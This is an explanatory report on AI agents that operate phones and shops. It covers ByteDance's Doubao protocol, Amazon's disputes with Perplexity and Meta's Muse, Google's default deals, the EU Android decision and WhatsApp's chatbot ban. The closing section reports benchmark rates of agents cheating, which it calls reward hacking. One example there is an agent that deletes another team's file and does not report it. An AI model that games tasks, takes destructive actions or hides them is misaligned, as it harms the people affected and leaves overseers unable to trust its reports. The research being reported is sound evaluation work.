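The second Doubao phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale on September 16, 2026. Regulators had approved it for use on Chinese networks on September 1, according to TechNode's *Nubia’s Doubao-powered AI agent phone clears network access approval* (2026). They had not decided whether apps must admit its agent.

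Two days before the sale, ByteDance published rules that it calls the Screen Automation Execution Protocol:

- For the first 30 days, Doubao operates only apps whose developers have agreed.
- After that, it gradually starts operating apps whose developers have not replied, according to how risky they are.
- It never operates an app whose developer has refused, and developers can change their answer at any time.

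Developers can also forbid only some actions, such as screenshots, simulated typing and changes to content, according to 新京报's *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单* (2026). But developers who don't respond within the month are treated as having consented, which could give ByteDance access to a very large number of small apps whose developers may never have heard of the protocol.

By October 14, 155 apps had refused. Tencent accounted for 66 of them, Alibaba for 23, the short-video company Kuaishou for 14 and the delivery company Meituan for 11. The taxi company Didi, two large banks, the three main mobile networks, and rival AI apps including DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. JD.com, the travel agency Ctrip and most of the big state banks were not on the list.

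According to 极客公园, companies that earn money from the time people spend in their apps tend to refuse outside agents, while companies that depend on orders from elsewhere tend to wait. The pattern is rough. The video services iQiyi and Bilibili depend on viewing time but had not refused, while two banks that don't depend on advertising had refused.

ByteDance's list gives no reasons. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests that social networks are concerned about private messages, shops about payments and refunds, banks about identity checks, and game companies about fairness. AI companies probably block outside agents because of competition, since an agent could use their apps as tools and keep the customers for itself.

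Owners of the new phone also had trouble when they weren't using the agent. From September 24, *Honor of Kings*, a Tencent game, logged them out and briefly suspended some accounts. ByteDance said Doubao had not touched the game, and reporters got the same warning with screen automation switched off. Many owners could play again by October 2. In *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026), a technology blogger told 定焦One that the game's security software may have reacted to what the phone could do. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, the software blocked people who were playing by hand.

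Doubao still reliably operates only ByteDance's and ZTE's own apps and a few others, such as Ctrip and the taxi company Caocao. In JD.com's app, it can compare prices and fill a basket, but the user has to make the payment. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) quotes ByteDance's example of an owner saying "Book me a car to the office". Caocao can get that order through the agent but Didi can't, so a service that refuses an agent also risks losing customers to a competitor.

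The Chinese start-up StepFun chose a different method for its own phone, the STEPX Neo, released in October. Its agent calls only the actions that other companies have opened to it, rather than reading screens. StepFun signed up nearly 100 companies this way, including Alipay, Meituan and Didi, all of which had refused Doubao. The drawback is that each company decides what the agent can do. Meituan opened its errand service but not its food delivery, and WeChat opened nothing. These companies seem to object less to agents than to losing control over what agents do in their apps.

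The Chinese state television report *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (央视新闻, 2026) presents both sides of the dispute and compares the protocol with robots.txt, the file websites use to tell search engines which pages they may collect. Website owners also resisted search engines until that file gave them a way to refuse. So far the protocol is only one company's promise about its own agent. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the programme that a standard declaration would save companies from negotiating over millions of apps one by one, but that regulators would have to guide it before it could become an industry standard.

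### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how it shops, following the appeals court's account:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
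3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and the case came to turn on that.

Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025. It accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf, in violation of Amazon's terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon also complained that Comet made shopping worse for its users and interfered with the personalised service Amazon had built over decades. Perplexity called this bullying and a threat to people's choice of assistant.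 It said that Comet kept customers' login details on their own computers, according to a news story that LexisNexis reposted.

In March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the judge thought an agent may break the law by entering accounts on a site that forbids it, even if the customer has given permission.

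The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the order on August 4. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They treated the Assistant as a tool, so the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. They also found that sending instructions to a customer's browser did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. The Californian claim failed for the same reason. The judges added that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

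Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit continues in the district court because the appeal concerned only a temporary order. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise retailers, call the decision an early and influential guide for companies in Amazon's position.

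The victory is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and their decision binds only federal courts in the western states. It also leaves Amazon's terms of service in force, so Amazon could still sue for breach of contract, and no judge has ordered it to let Comet in. PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn’t a Hacker* (2026) reports advice from the law firm Ropes & Gray that websites can put sensitive data behind a login, detect bots and limit how fast they make requests.

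The ruling also depends on how Perplexity built Comet. Ropes & Gray warns that the outcome could differ if an agent maker's own servers contacted a website directly. Rabbit's R1 worked that way, and so does Muse.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon's next dispute began on September 20, 2026, ten days after it lost its request for a rehearing in the Perplexity case. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon had blocked Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency, after Meta refused its request to leave Amazon out of the assistant. Anyone who sends Muse to Amazon now gets a pop-up notice that the agent is not authorised to use the site.

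TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports Amazon's two main complaints, that Muse entered the store without disclosing that it was an agent or that Meta ran it, and that it captured customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not directly see a password or payment method, because Meta keeps them in secure storage that the AI model cannot access.

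These accounts of the passwords may both be true. Meta's point matters because a model that never receives a password can't be made to repeat it. Amazon objects to Meta itself having the password, and a customer who types an Amazon password into Muse has given it to Meta, however well Meta then protects it. Rabbit's customers accepted the same arrangement.

Meta's explanation doesn't address the complaint about disclosure. Amazon evidently recognised Muse well enough to block it, but a shop that has to guess which visitors are agents will sometimes guess wrong, and may then refuse a customer's ordinary purchase.

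Other companies gave Muse access. Meta had recruited large retailers as partners, and Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other businesses, agreed to let Muse users pay through its Shop Pay service, as Albu (2026) reported in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*. Shopify also lets agents that work in a customer's browser update the checkout and, once the buyer confirms, place the order, according to Southern (2026) in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*. Shopify already had a similar rule in 2025, when it posted a notice on its merchants' sites forbidding agents to complete a payment without a final review.

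Shopify made much of this choice for its merchants. *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026) found that a default setting shared eligible shops' products with Meta on launch day. Small shops probably gain from being where customers look, but a merchant who never opened the settings has consented to Muse only by not objecting, like a developer who said nothing about Doubao.

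TechSpot reports that Amazon is working to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI as well as Meta. In November 2025, it told several of OpenAI's web crawlers to stay off its pages, while Walmart, Target and Etsy were signing partnerships with ChatGPT, according to Modern Retail (2025). Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet", the e-commerce analyst Scot Wingo told Modern Retail.

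### How a service refuses an agent

The restrictions in these disputes fall into four general kinds, and each relies on something different.

| Kind of restriction | Example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Published instructions | Amazon's notices to OpenAI's crawlers, or a refusal under ByteDance's protocol | The agent's maker choosing to obey |
| Terms of service | Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves | A court willing to enforce the contract |
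| Technical blocks | Amazon's pop-up for Muse, or the security controls in Chinese apps | The service recognising an agent without stopping real customers |
| Access by agreement | Shop Pay for Muse, or Meituan's errands for StepFun | Both companies agreeing on what the agent may do |

Technical blocks can hurt people they weren't meant to stop. Qin Xiang, an AI software engineer, told 定焦One that blind people use the same Android accessibility functions as some agents, so a service can't simply turn those functions off. Agreements between shops and agent companies avoid that problem, but they are slow to arrange and favour companies large enough for a shop to bother negotiating with.

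### The right to send a helper

Agent makers argue that people may send an agent anywhere they may go themselves. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* summarises Perplexity's view that an agent inherits an account holder's permission to browse, compare and buy, because it does only what that customer asks. Perplexity compared Comet's Assistant with Apple's Safari browser, which fills in an address and card number at the checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a browser that passively displays a page, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. The appeals court didn't settle which comparison was better.

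The comparison with a browser is persuasive because a shop that can block agents could also block other tools people use to read websites, such as password managers, translation tools, screen readers and ad blockers. If a shop could decide which programs its customers may use, it could ban the ones that save them money. An agent maker with nothing to hide might still resist identifying its agent, because if every agent had to identify itself, a shop could block all of them except its own.

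Services answer with four objections.

**Security** is the most serious concern. An agent that holds a customer's login can do harm if someone hijacks it with hidden instructions, and it's unclear who would have to repay the customer for any losses. 极客公园 notes that the Chinese industry has no agreed way to divide responsibility among the agent's maker, the app and the user when an agent makes a wrong payment or posts something by mistake.

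**Fraud** is a related reason to block agents. Banks and social networks treat simulated taps as a sign of attack, and an exception for well-behaved agents might also let in criminals who imitate them.

Consent involves more people than the customer. A shop is a party to every sale and may have its own reasons to refuse a particular intermediary. On a messaging app, the agent also reads messages from friends and colleagues, who never agreed to send them to ByteDance. The consent objection is much stronger for WeChat than for a shop's public price list.

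The broadest objection concerns **the customer relationship**. If an agent picks the wrong size or a slow delivery option, the customer may blame the shop. But the objection also covers the shop's wish to recommend products and keep the customer coming back to its own app, which gives the customer no reason to want the agent kept out.

Comparing an agent to a helper running an errand only partly supports either side. A shop doesn't ask a neighbour buying milk who sent them, but a neighbour doesn't usually work for a company with its own shopping business or keep records of what millions of other people bought. Amazon prefers to compare agents with delivery and travel companies, which identify themselves. A human helper must also leave a shop if asked, so a customer's permission to act for them doesn't settle whether the shop must serve the helper.

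Amazon told Forbes that outside agents should operate openly and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". The demand for openness is easy to defend, since a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can check purchases more carefully and trace mistakes. The second demand lets Amazon refuse any agent. Rules could require openness without giving shops that power, for example by making them admit any agent that identifies itself and asks the customer before paying.

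Neither Amazon nor Meta has been consistent about outside agents. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026) reports that Amazon annoyed dozens of online shops by copying their products into its own store without asking and letting its Buy for Me agent order from them. One merchant told Bloomberg she first thought she was getting customers. Then people began complaining because Amazon's automatically generated listings did not always match the goods, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent*. Amazon let shops opt out, and Meta could have offered Amazon roughly the same option. Meta has also restricted other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp.

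### Advertising and data

Both sides also have a lot of money at stake. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue and probably a much larger share of its profit, since an advertisement costs less to deliver than a parcel. Sellers pay for a place at the top of the search results because shoppers see it. An agent that reads the whole page and picks the cheapest suitable product makes that place worth less.

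China's largest apps face a similar loss. Zhang Yi, who runs the research firm iiMedia, told 定焦One that a person booking a hotel through WeChat passes advertising space on each screen. If an agent made the booking in the background, Tencent would still collect its payment fee and commission but would lose the advertising. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought a food delivery company could end up only managing couriers. He compared this to WeChat replacing text messages and leaving the mobile networks to carry data.

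Zhang thought the threat was greatest when a customer names a product but no shop, and the agent chooses between JD.com and Taobao. Shops then have to please the agent's maker, and sellers no longer gain much by paying for a good position in a shop's search results.

That choice is also valuable to the agent's maker, which casts some doubt on whether the agent can be neutral. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. It could learn from Muse's errands what people want, what they compare and what they finally pay, as Amazon now does for purchases in its own shop. An agent's maker could also charge shops for recommending them, which would move the advertising from the shop to the agent. Customers would then be better off only if the agent were more candid than the shop about who paid.

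ByteDance has the same conflict within one company. Its main income comes from ads between videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and an agent that chose videos and products for people would weaken that business. Zhang thinks ByteDance could make up the loss if Doubao sent shoppers to Douyin's own store, where it would earn the sales commission and could also charge a referral fee. A phone maker might also hesitate. Guo Tianxiang of the research firm IDC told 定焦One that most Android makers in China depend on income from preinstalled apps, app distribution and search. He said ZTE and Lenovo have been the keenest to work with ByteDance because it helps them catch up with larger rivals.

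Companies with a popular app can keep more of this income by supplying the agent themselves. Alibaba blocks Doubao from its apps, but its own assistant, Qwen, can already order through Taobao's fast-delivery service. Amazon blocks Muse and puts Alexa in its search bar. EMARKETER warned that if Amazon succeeds, online retail could split into closed systems with fewer choices and less transparent prices. People would also have a different agent for each shop, which would remove much of the reason to have one.

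Agreements look most likely where an agent brings in orders that a company would not otherwise get. Qin expects them for rides, takeaways and tickets, as long as the companies keep their central transaction data. Luckin Coffee has already opened its ordering system to Qwen. Qin is much less hopeful about WeChat, Taobao and Alipay, because a share of the revenue can't easily make up for losing control of payments, recommendations and the record of who knows whom.

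## Laws and court orders on defaults and access

Amazon and Tencent can keep agents out of their own shops and apps. The companies behind phones and messaging apps have wider power because they choose which assistant people get by default and which functions rival assistants may use. Courts and regulators have begun to limit this power. A US court restricted the deals Google can make to place its Gemini app, and the European Union ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants. Competition authorities in Italy, the EU and Brazil acted against WhatsApp's ban on general-purpose chatbots.

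### What a default is worth

In 2021 Google paid more than $26 billion to be the default search engine on other companies' products. PPC Land lists Apple, Samsung, Mozilla, AT&T, T-Mobile and Motorola among the recipients. The figure emerged in an antitrust case that the US Justice Department brought in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Mehta (2025) wrote in *United States v. Google LLC* that these default positions were the most efficient way for a search engine to reach people, and that Google "paid billions to lock them up".

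The payments show what the position was worth to Google, but not how many people would otherwise have used another search engine. Google says people choose it because it is better. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much the default matters, run with US adults who searched on desktop or laptop computers. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months, and 1,461 people completed the study. About 96% of them used Google at the start, and the researchers randomly assigned these users to four groups.

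| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches at first | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | 1% | 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked people to choose a default and showed them how to set it | 2% | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 60% | 22% |
| Default Change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 73% | 40% |

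Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference, so few Google users were stuck with one they knew they didn't want. Trying Bing had a much larger effect. A third of those who were paid to switch to it for two weeks kept it when asked to choose again. In an exit survey, 66% of those who chose to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected.

Comparing the Default Change and Switch Bonus groups suggests that inattention explains a little under half of the default's lasting effect, and preference the rest. Of every 100 Google users in the Default Change group, 81 accepted the $10. About 50 were still using Bing after a week, and the number settled at around 40 after four weeks. In the Switch Bonus group, where people tried Bing and then had to make a deliberate choice, only 22 in 100 ended up with it. So about 22 of the 40 probably preferred Bing by then, including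 two or three who would have chosen it without a trial. The other 18 probably preferred Google but had not switched back.

The exit survey gave a similar split. Among people in the Default Change group who still used Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it. The subtraction may overstate inattention, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one, so more people had a chance to find that they liked Bing.

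Allcott and colleagues then used the results to simulate policies. Making Bing the default in every browser would cut Google's share by 39 percentage points but cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would be left with a search engine they liked less. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points at almost no overall cost to users.

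The participants were paid survey takers, younger and better educated than the average American. Microsoft, which owns Bing, supplied some of the data. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

### Why assistants may be different

Some differences between search engines and AI agents should make defaults weaker for agents. Most Google users in the experiment had little experience of Bing, whereas hundreds of millions of people have already tried ChatGPT. Most workers with access to both Copilot and ChatGPT choose ChatGPT, even though Copilot is built into Windows. People may also notice an agent's mistakes, such as sending a taxi to the wrong address, more readily than poor search results. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, its share fell by only about three percentage points,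 which could have been chance.

Other differences should make defaults stronger. The experiment suggested that changing a search engine takes almost no effort. An agent may hold years of preferences and connections to email, calendars and shops, which its owner would have to set up again elsewhere. The researchers also warned that switching may be harder on phones, which they did not test.

The largest difference between search engines and AI assistants is that assistants need access to other apps. Bing can do everything a search engine needs to do once people make it their default, but ChatGPT doesn't get Gemini's control of other apps even when it is an Android phone's default assistant. A law that deals only with defaults could therefore let people choose any assistant but leave only one able to complete their tasks.

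### The US limits on Gemini deals

Mehta issued his decision on remedies in September 2025 and the final order on December 5. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he extended the limits on search deals to AI products so that Google could not repeat with Gemini what it had done with search. Testimony in April 2025 had shown that Google was already paying Samsung every month to preinstall Gemini, starting that January.

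The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets these limits for devices sold in the United States:

- Google cannot require a phone maker to install or promote Gemini in return for a licence to Google Play, its app store.
- It cannot make payments or licences depend on a company leaving out rival AI products.
- It cannot make payment for placing Gemini depend on the placement of another Google app, or on placement on another device.
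- Any deal that pays for the placement of Gemini must end within a year.
- Deals that make Gemini a default in Apple's products or in another company's browser must also let that company promote rivals.

The ban on tying Gemini to Google Play may matter most, because few phone makers outside China could sell an Android phone without Google's store. Google can still legally pay for the default position as long as the deals are not exclusive and last no more than a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

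Critics consider this too weak. Tech Policy Press pointed out that Mehta himself expected phone makers and browser companies to keep choosing Google for search, because no other company could outbid it. That argument is weaker for assistants, because OpenAI and Meta have the money to bid for a place on a phone, and Samsung has already put Perplexity on the Galaxy S26 alongside Gemini. Yearly renewal gives such companies a chance to bid each year, although only a large company could afford to make many bids.

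The judgment probably doesn't affect Apple's deal to base its own models on Gemini, because iPhone owners see Siri, not a Google app.

The remedy lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the plaintiff states filed their own appeal in February. The judgment does not require Google to let a rival assistant operate other apps, even if a phone maker installs that assistant and gives it a prominent button.

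### Android under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on very large platform companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to give other companies free access to the hardware and software features that its own services use. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued in a July paper that rival AI companies need such a rule because ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. The US case took more than five years from the first complaint to the final judgment.

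On July 16, 2026, the European Commission told Google how to apply Article 6(7) to AI assistants, after opening the procedure in January and publishing a draft in April. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that such a decision is legally binding but doesn't itself carry a fine, because its purpose is to specify how a company must comply.

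The decision covers 11 Android features. The table sorts them into the four groups used in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and the last column shows where Google may require a rival to pass a certification process before getting access.

| What the assistant needs to do | Features Google must open | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Start when the user wants it | Long press on the home button; a wake word that works with the screen off | No |
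| Understand the situation | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on what the user is doing; live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Yes, except for the live input |
| Act | Declared actions in other apps; screen automation; phone settings | Yes |
| Run well | Google's AI models on the phone; the rival's own models on the phone; working in the background | No |

The user must agree before an assistant gets any of these features. With that agreement and a certificate, ChatGPT could order a taxi on an Android phone in the EU much as Gemini does, even if it isn't the phone's default assistant. Google must provide the features on other manufacturers' phones as well as its own. Manufacturers can still sell the default position, so Google could pay Samsung to open Gemini from the side button, but a user who preferred ChatGPT would no longer have to return to Gemini to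 get a task done.

Google has until August 1, 2027, to make most of the changes, which should come with Android 18. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. It must publish draft certification rules by February 1, 2027, and start accepting applications on May 1. Each decision should take no more than four weeks.

Certification is the most disputed part. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that the Commission added it after publishing the draft, and that it covers the features most valuable to competitors. Google, or a certifier it approves, will decide which competitors qualify. Some of the tests are vague, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant on consistent evidence that it could cause severe and immediate harm.

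In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission had written that a gatekeeper could not be left to decide which companies benefit from Article 6(7). Wolters Kluwer's most likely explanation for the change is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the watches and headphones in the Apple case. That seems reasonable, since an agent that can press any button in a banking app could do far more harm than headphones. But Google has a commercial reason to find fault with ChatGPT, and outsiders will struggle to check its decisions. The draft would have required Google to publish regular progress reports, but the final version requires only one public report on each feature unless the Commission asks for more.

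The list of restricted features is also odd in that an assistant may need a certificate to change the screen's brightness but not to receive a live feed from the microphone and camera. The user must agree to the feed, and Google must apply the same conditions to others as to itself, but recording other people seems at least as sensitive as changing a setting.

Google asked the EU's General Court in September 2026 to overturn the decision and another that requires it to share search data with competitors. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google appealed on privacy and security grounds. An appeal does not normally suspend a Commission decision, so the 2027 deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise.

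### The iPhone under the same law

The Commission's first decisions under Article 6(7), in March 2025, concerned Apple and dealt mainly with how other companies' devices work with the iPhone. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says they cover nine iPhone features, including notifications on smartwatches, faster wireless transfers and the short-range radio used for contactless payments. This should remove some of the limits that held back Pebble on the iPhone, and could help a pendant or a pocket device like the Muse Charm work with an iPhone in Europe. Apple has challenged the order in the General Court.

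These decisions don't give ChatGPT the access to other apps that Siri has. In principle the same article could require Apple to provide it, and Apple evidently sees the risk. In May 2026 Apple submitted a long response to the draft measures for Android, although they applied only to Google. Among other things, it argued that the Commission was wrong to require access for uses that a gatekeeper doesn't pursue with its own services.

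Japan has gone further on voice assistants. Its smartphone software law, which took full effect in December 2025, covers both Apple and Google, and Apple lets iPhone owners there assign the side button to another company's assistant.

### WhatsApp's ban on general-purpose chatbots

In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses using WhatsApp. From January 15, 2026, a company could still run a chatbot to answer its own customers, but it could not offer a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they would withdraw their assistants, leaving Meta AI as the only general-purpose one. Meta said the service existed to help businesses talk to customers, and that chatbots put a heavy load on its systems.

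Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule in December 2025, and Brazil's authority did the same in January. Meta exempted phone numbers in both countries from it. The European Commission opened its own investigation in December, and Meta then offered to admit rivals in Europe for a fee.

On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. It acted under ordinary competition law instead of the Digital Markets Act, using interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent harm during an investigation. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that this was the Commission's first such order since 2019. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

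Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Teresa Ribera, who heads EU competition policy, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, but gave no details. Without the figures, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Meta was recovering its costs or pricing rivals out. Meta's complaint has some merit, since a popular chatbot can send far more messages than a shop that confirms deliveries.

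The Commission has since published the full decision. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fees had restored real access.

The speed of the Commission's action matters as much as its content. The Commission acted within eight months of Meta's announcement, whereas the US search case began after Google had held its position for years. But if a temporary order turns out to be wrong, Meta will have carried its rivals' traffic for up to three years without payment.

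The order gives rivals much less than the Android decision does. A chatbot on WhatsApp receives the messages people send to it, but it can't read their other chats or press buttons in their apps. WhatsApp could still be a cheap way for a small company to offer an agent that does its work on a server, as Rabbit now does through Telegram and iMessage.

### The privacy and security objection

Google says the Android decision would give outside software deep permissions that bypass the phone's safety protections (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Apple gives similar reasons for limiting what other companies' watches can do with an iPhone.

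There is good evidence of the danger. Criminals have used Android's accessibility functions for years to read banking screens and tap buttons on victims' phones, and screen automation offers similar powers. Even a well-meaning company can make a weak product, as the leaked keys at Rabbit and the flaws in Muse showed. A phone owner may also agree to a request for access without understanding it. The Commission accepted much of this when it allowed certification for five features.

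The evidence that only the platform's own assistant can be safe is much weaker. Gemini is also vulnerable to prompt injection, and Google warns of unapproved purchases. Phone makers have also given deep access to other companies' assistants when it served their interests, as Samsung did for Perplexity and ZTE did for ByteDance. In the Apple case, the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper can't justify restrictions merely by saying that outsiders can't be trusted, because nobody else can verify that judgement.

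PCs offer a long but ambiguous precedent. The openness of Windows has helped outside agents, but it has also made malicious software easier to write. No one can yet compare the safety of certified rivals with that of Gemini, since Google hasn't certified any. For now, the evidence supports putting all assistants, including Google's own, through the same tests before they get sensitive access more than it supports reserving that access for one company.

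Meta's case on WhatsApp was weaker on this point because it rested mainly on load and cost, which are reasons to charge a fair price or limit the number of messages but don't require a ban.

### Effects on what people use

The best measurements of the effect of choice screens come from search engines. Google began offering a choice of search engines on new Android phones in Europe after the European Commission fined it in 2018. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, cited by Allcott and colleagues, found that this had only a small effect on market shares. Allcott and colleagues simulated a choice screen in Chrome on desktop computers and estimated a similarly small effect, with Bing's share rising by 1.3 percentage points.

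A choice screen did much more in Russia, where regulators made Google offer one in 2017. The share of Android searches that went to Yandex, a Russian search engine, rose from under 40% to about half by the end of 2018. Russians already knew Yandex well, so they didn't need to try it first. A choice screen for assistants might therefore help ChatGPT, which people also know, but do little for an unfamiliar start-up.

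No comparable figures exist for AI assistants. Android's new access rules don't take effect until 2027, and the US limits on Gemini deals have applied for only a year, during which Gemini was also improving. Neither Meta nor the Commission has published how many people have used rival chatbots on WhatsApp since the June order.

iPhone owners in the EU still don't have Siri AI, possibly because of the Digital Markets Act. Apple blames the act, but the European Commission has not ordered the company to keep Siri AI off phones in the EU.

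## Who can limit, record and stop an agent

Laws on defaults and access affect which agents reach people. Once an agent is working, someone must also be able to limit what it does, check what it did and stop it. Oversight hooks are the points where a user, company or regulator can do this, and who controls them depends largely on how the agent reached the user.

The table compares four routes to users, using as examples the Muse Charm, Gemini on Android, the Muse or ChatGPT app on an iPhone, and Perplexity's Comet browser.

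| | Dedicated device | Built-in assistant | Another company's app | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the AI model? | The device maker | The operating system's owner | The app's maker | Usually the agent's maker |
| Who sets permissions? | The maker writes the options; the user connects accounts | The system's owner writes the options; the user chooses; app developers decide which actions to publish | The system's owner limits what the app can do on the phone; the app's maker and the user settle the rest | The agent's maker, sometimes with no settings for the user |
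| Who requires confirmation? | The device maker | The system's owner, with some input from app developers | The app's maker | The agent's maker |
| Who keeps the log? | The device maker | The system's owner, if it keeps one | The app's maker | The agent's maker |
| Who can stop a running task? | The maker, and the user if the maker provides a control | The user and the system's owner | The app's maker, and the user if the app has a control | The agent's maker, and the user if the browser has a control |
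| Who can switch the service off? | The device maker | The system's owner | The app's maker; the app store's owner can also remove the app | The agent's maker |

Users mostly choose among options that a company has written. The table leaves out shops and other services, which can refuse an agent on any route.

On a dedicated device, one company controls nearly every means of limiting, recording or stopping an agent, which is how Humane could stop every Ai Pin at once. An iPhone app also has to respect Apple's limits, but these cover only what happens on the phone. Muse does its work on Meta's server, so Apple could only remove it from the App Store.

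### The choice of model

Few people choose the model behind their assistant, yet models differ greatly in how often they cheat. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker covering 20 models. For each model, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it might involve tampering with the program that scores the agent's work or doing something off limits to reach its goal.

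*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
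| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best and worst Google models in the test are almost as far apart as the best and worst overall. If Google moved an assistant from Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the user might notice only faster answers. Flash models are cheaper, and a company that gives an assistant away to hundreds of millions of people has a good reason to use a cheap model. Changing the default can also reduce cheating, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5.

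These rates don't measure how often an agent would mishandle a taxi booking, because Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios that left room for cheating. The margins of error are also wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the worst is far too large to be chance.

The ranking also depends on the type of danger. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, Faisal reports. For an agent that reads strangers' emails and shop listings, this resistance may matter more than a tendency to take shortcuts.

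Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The UK government's AI Security Institute has found the same kind of behaviour. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of about 14%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

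### Permissions

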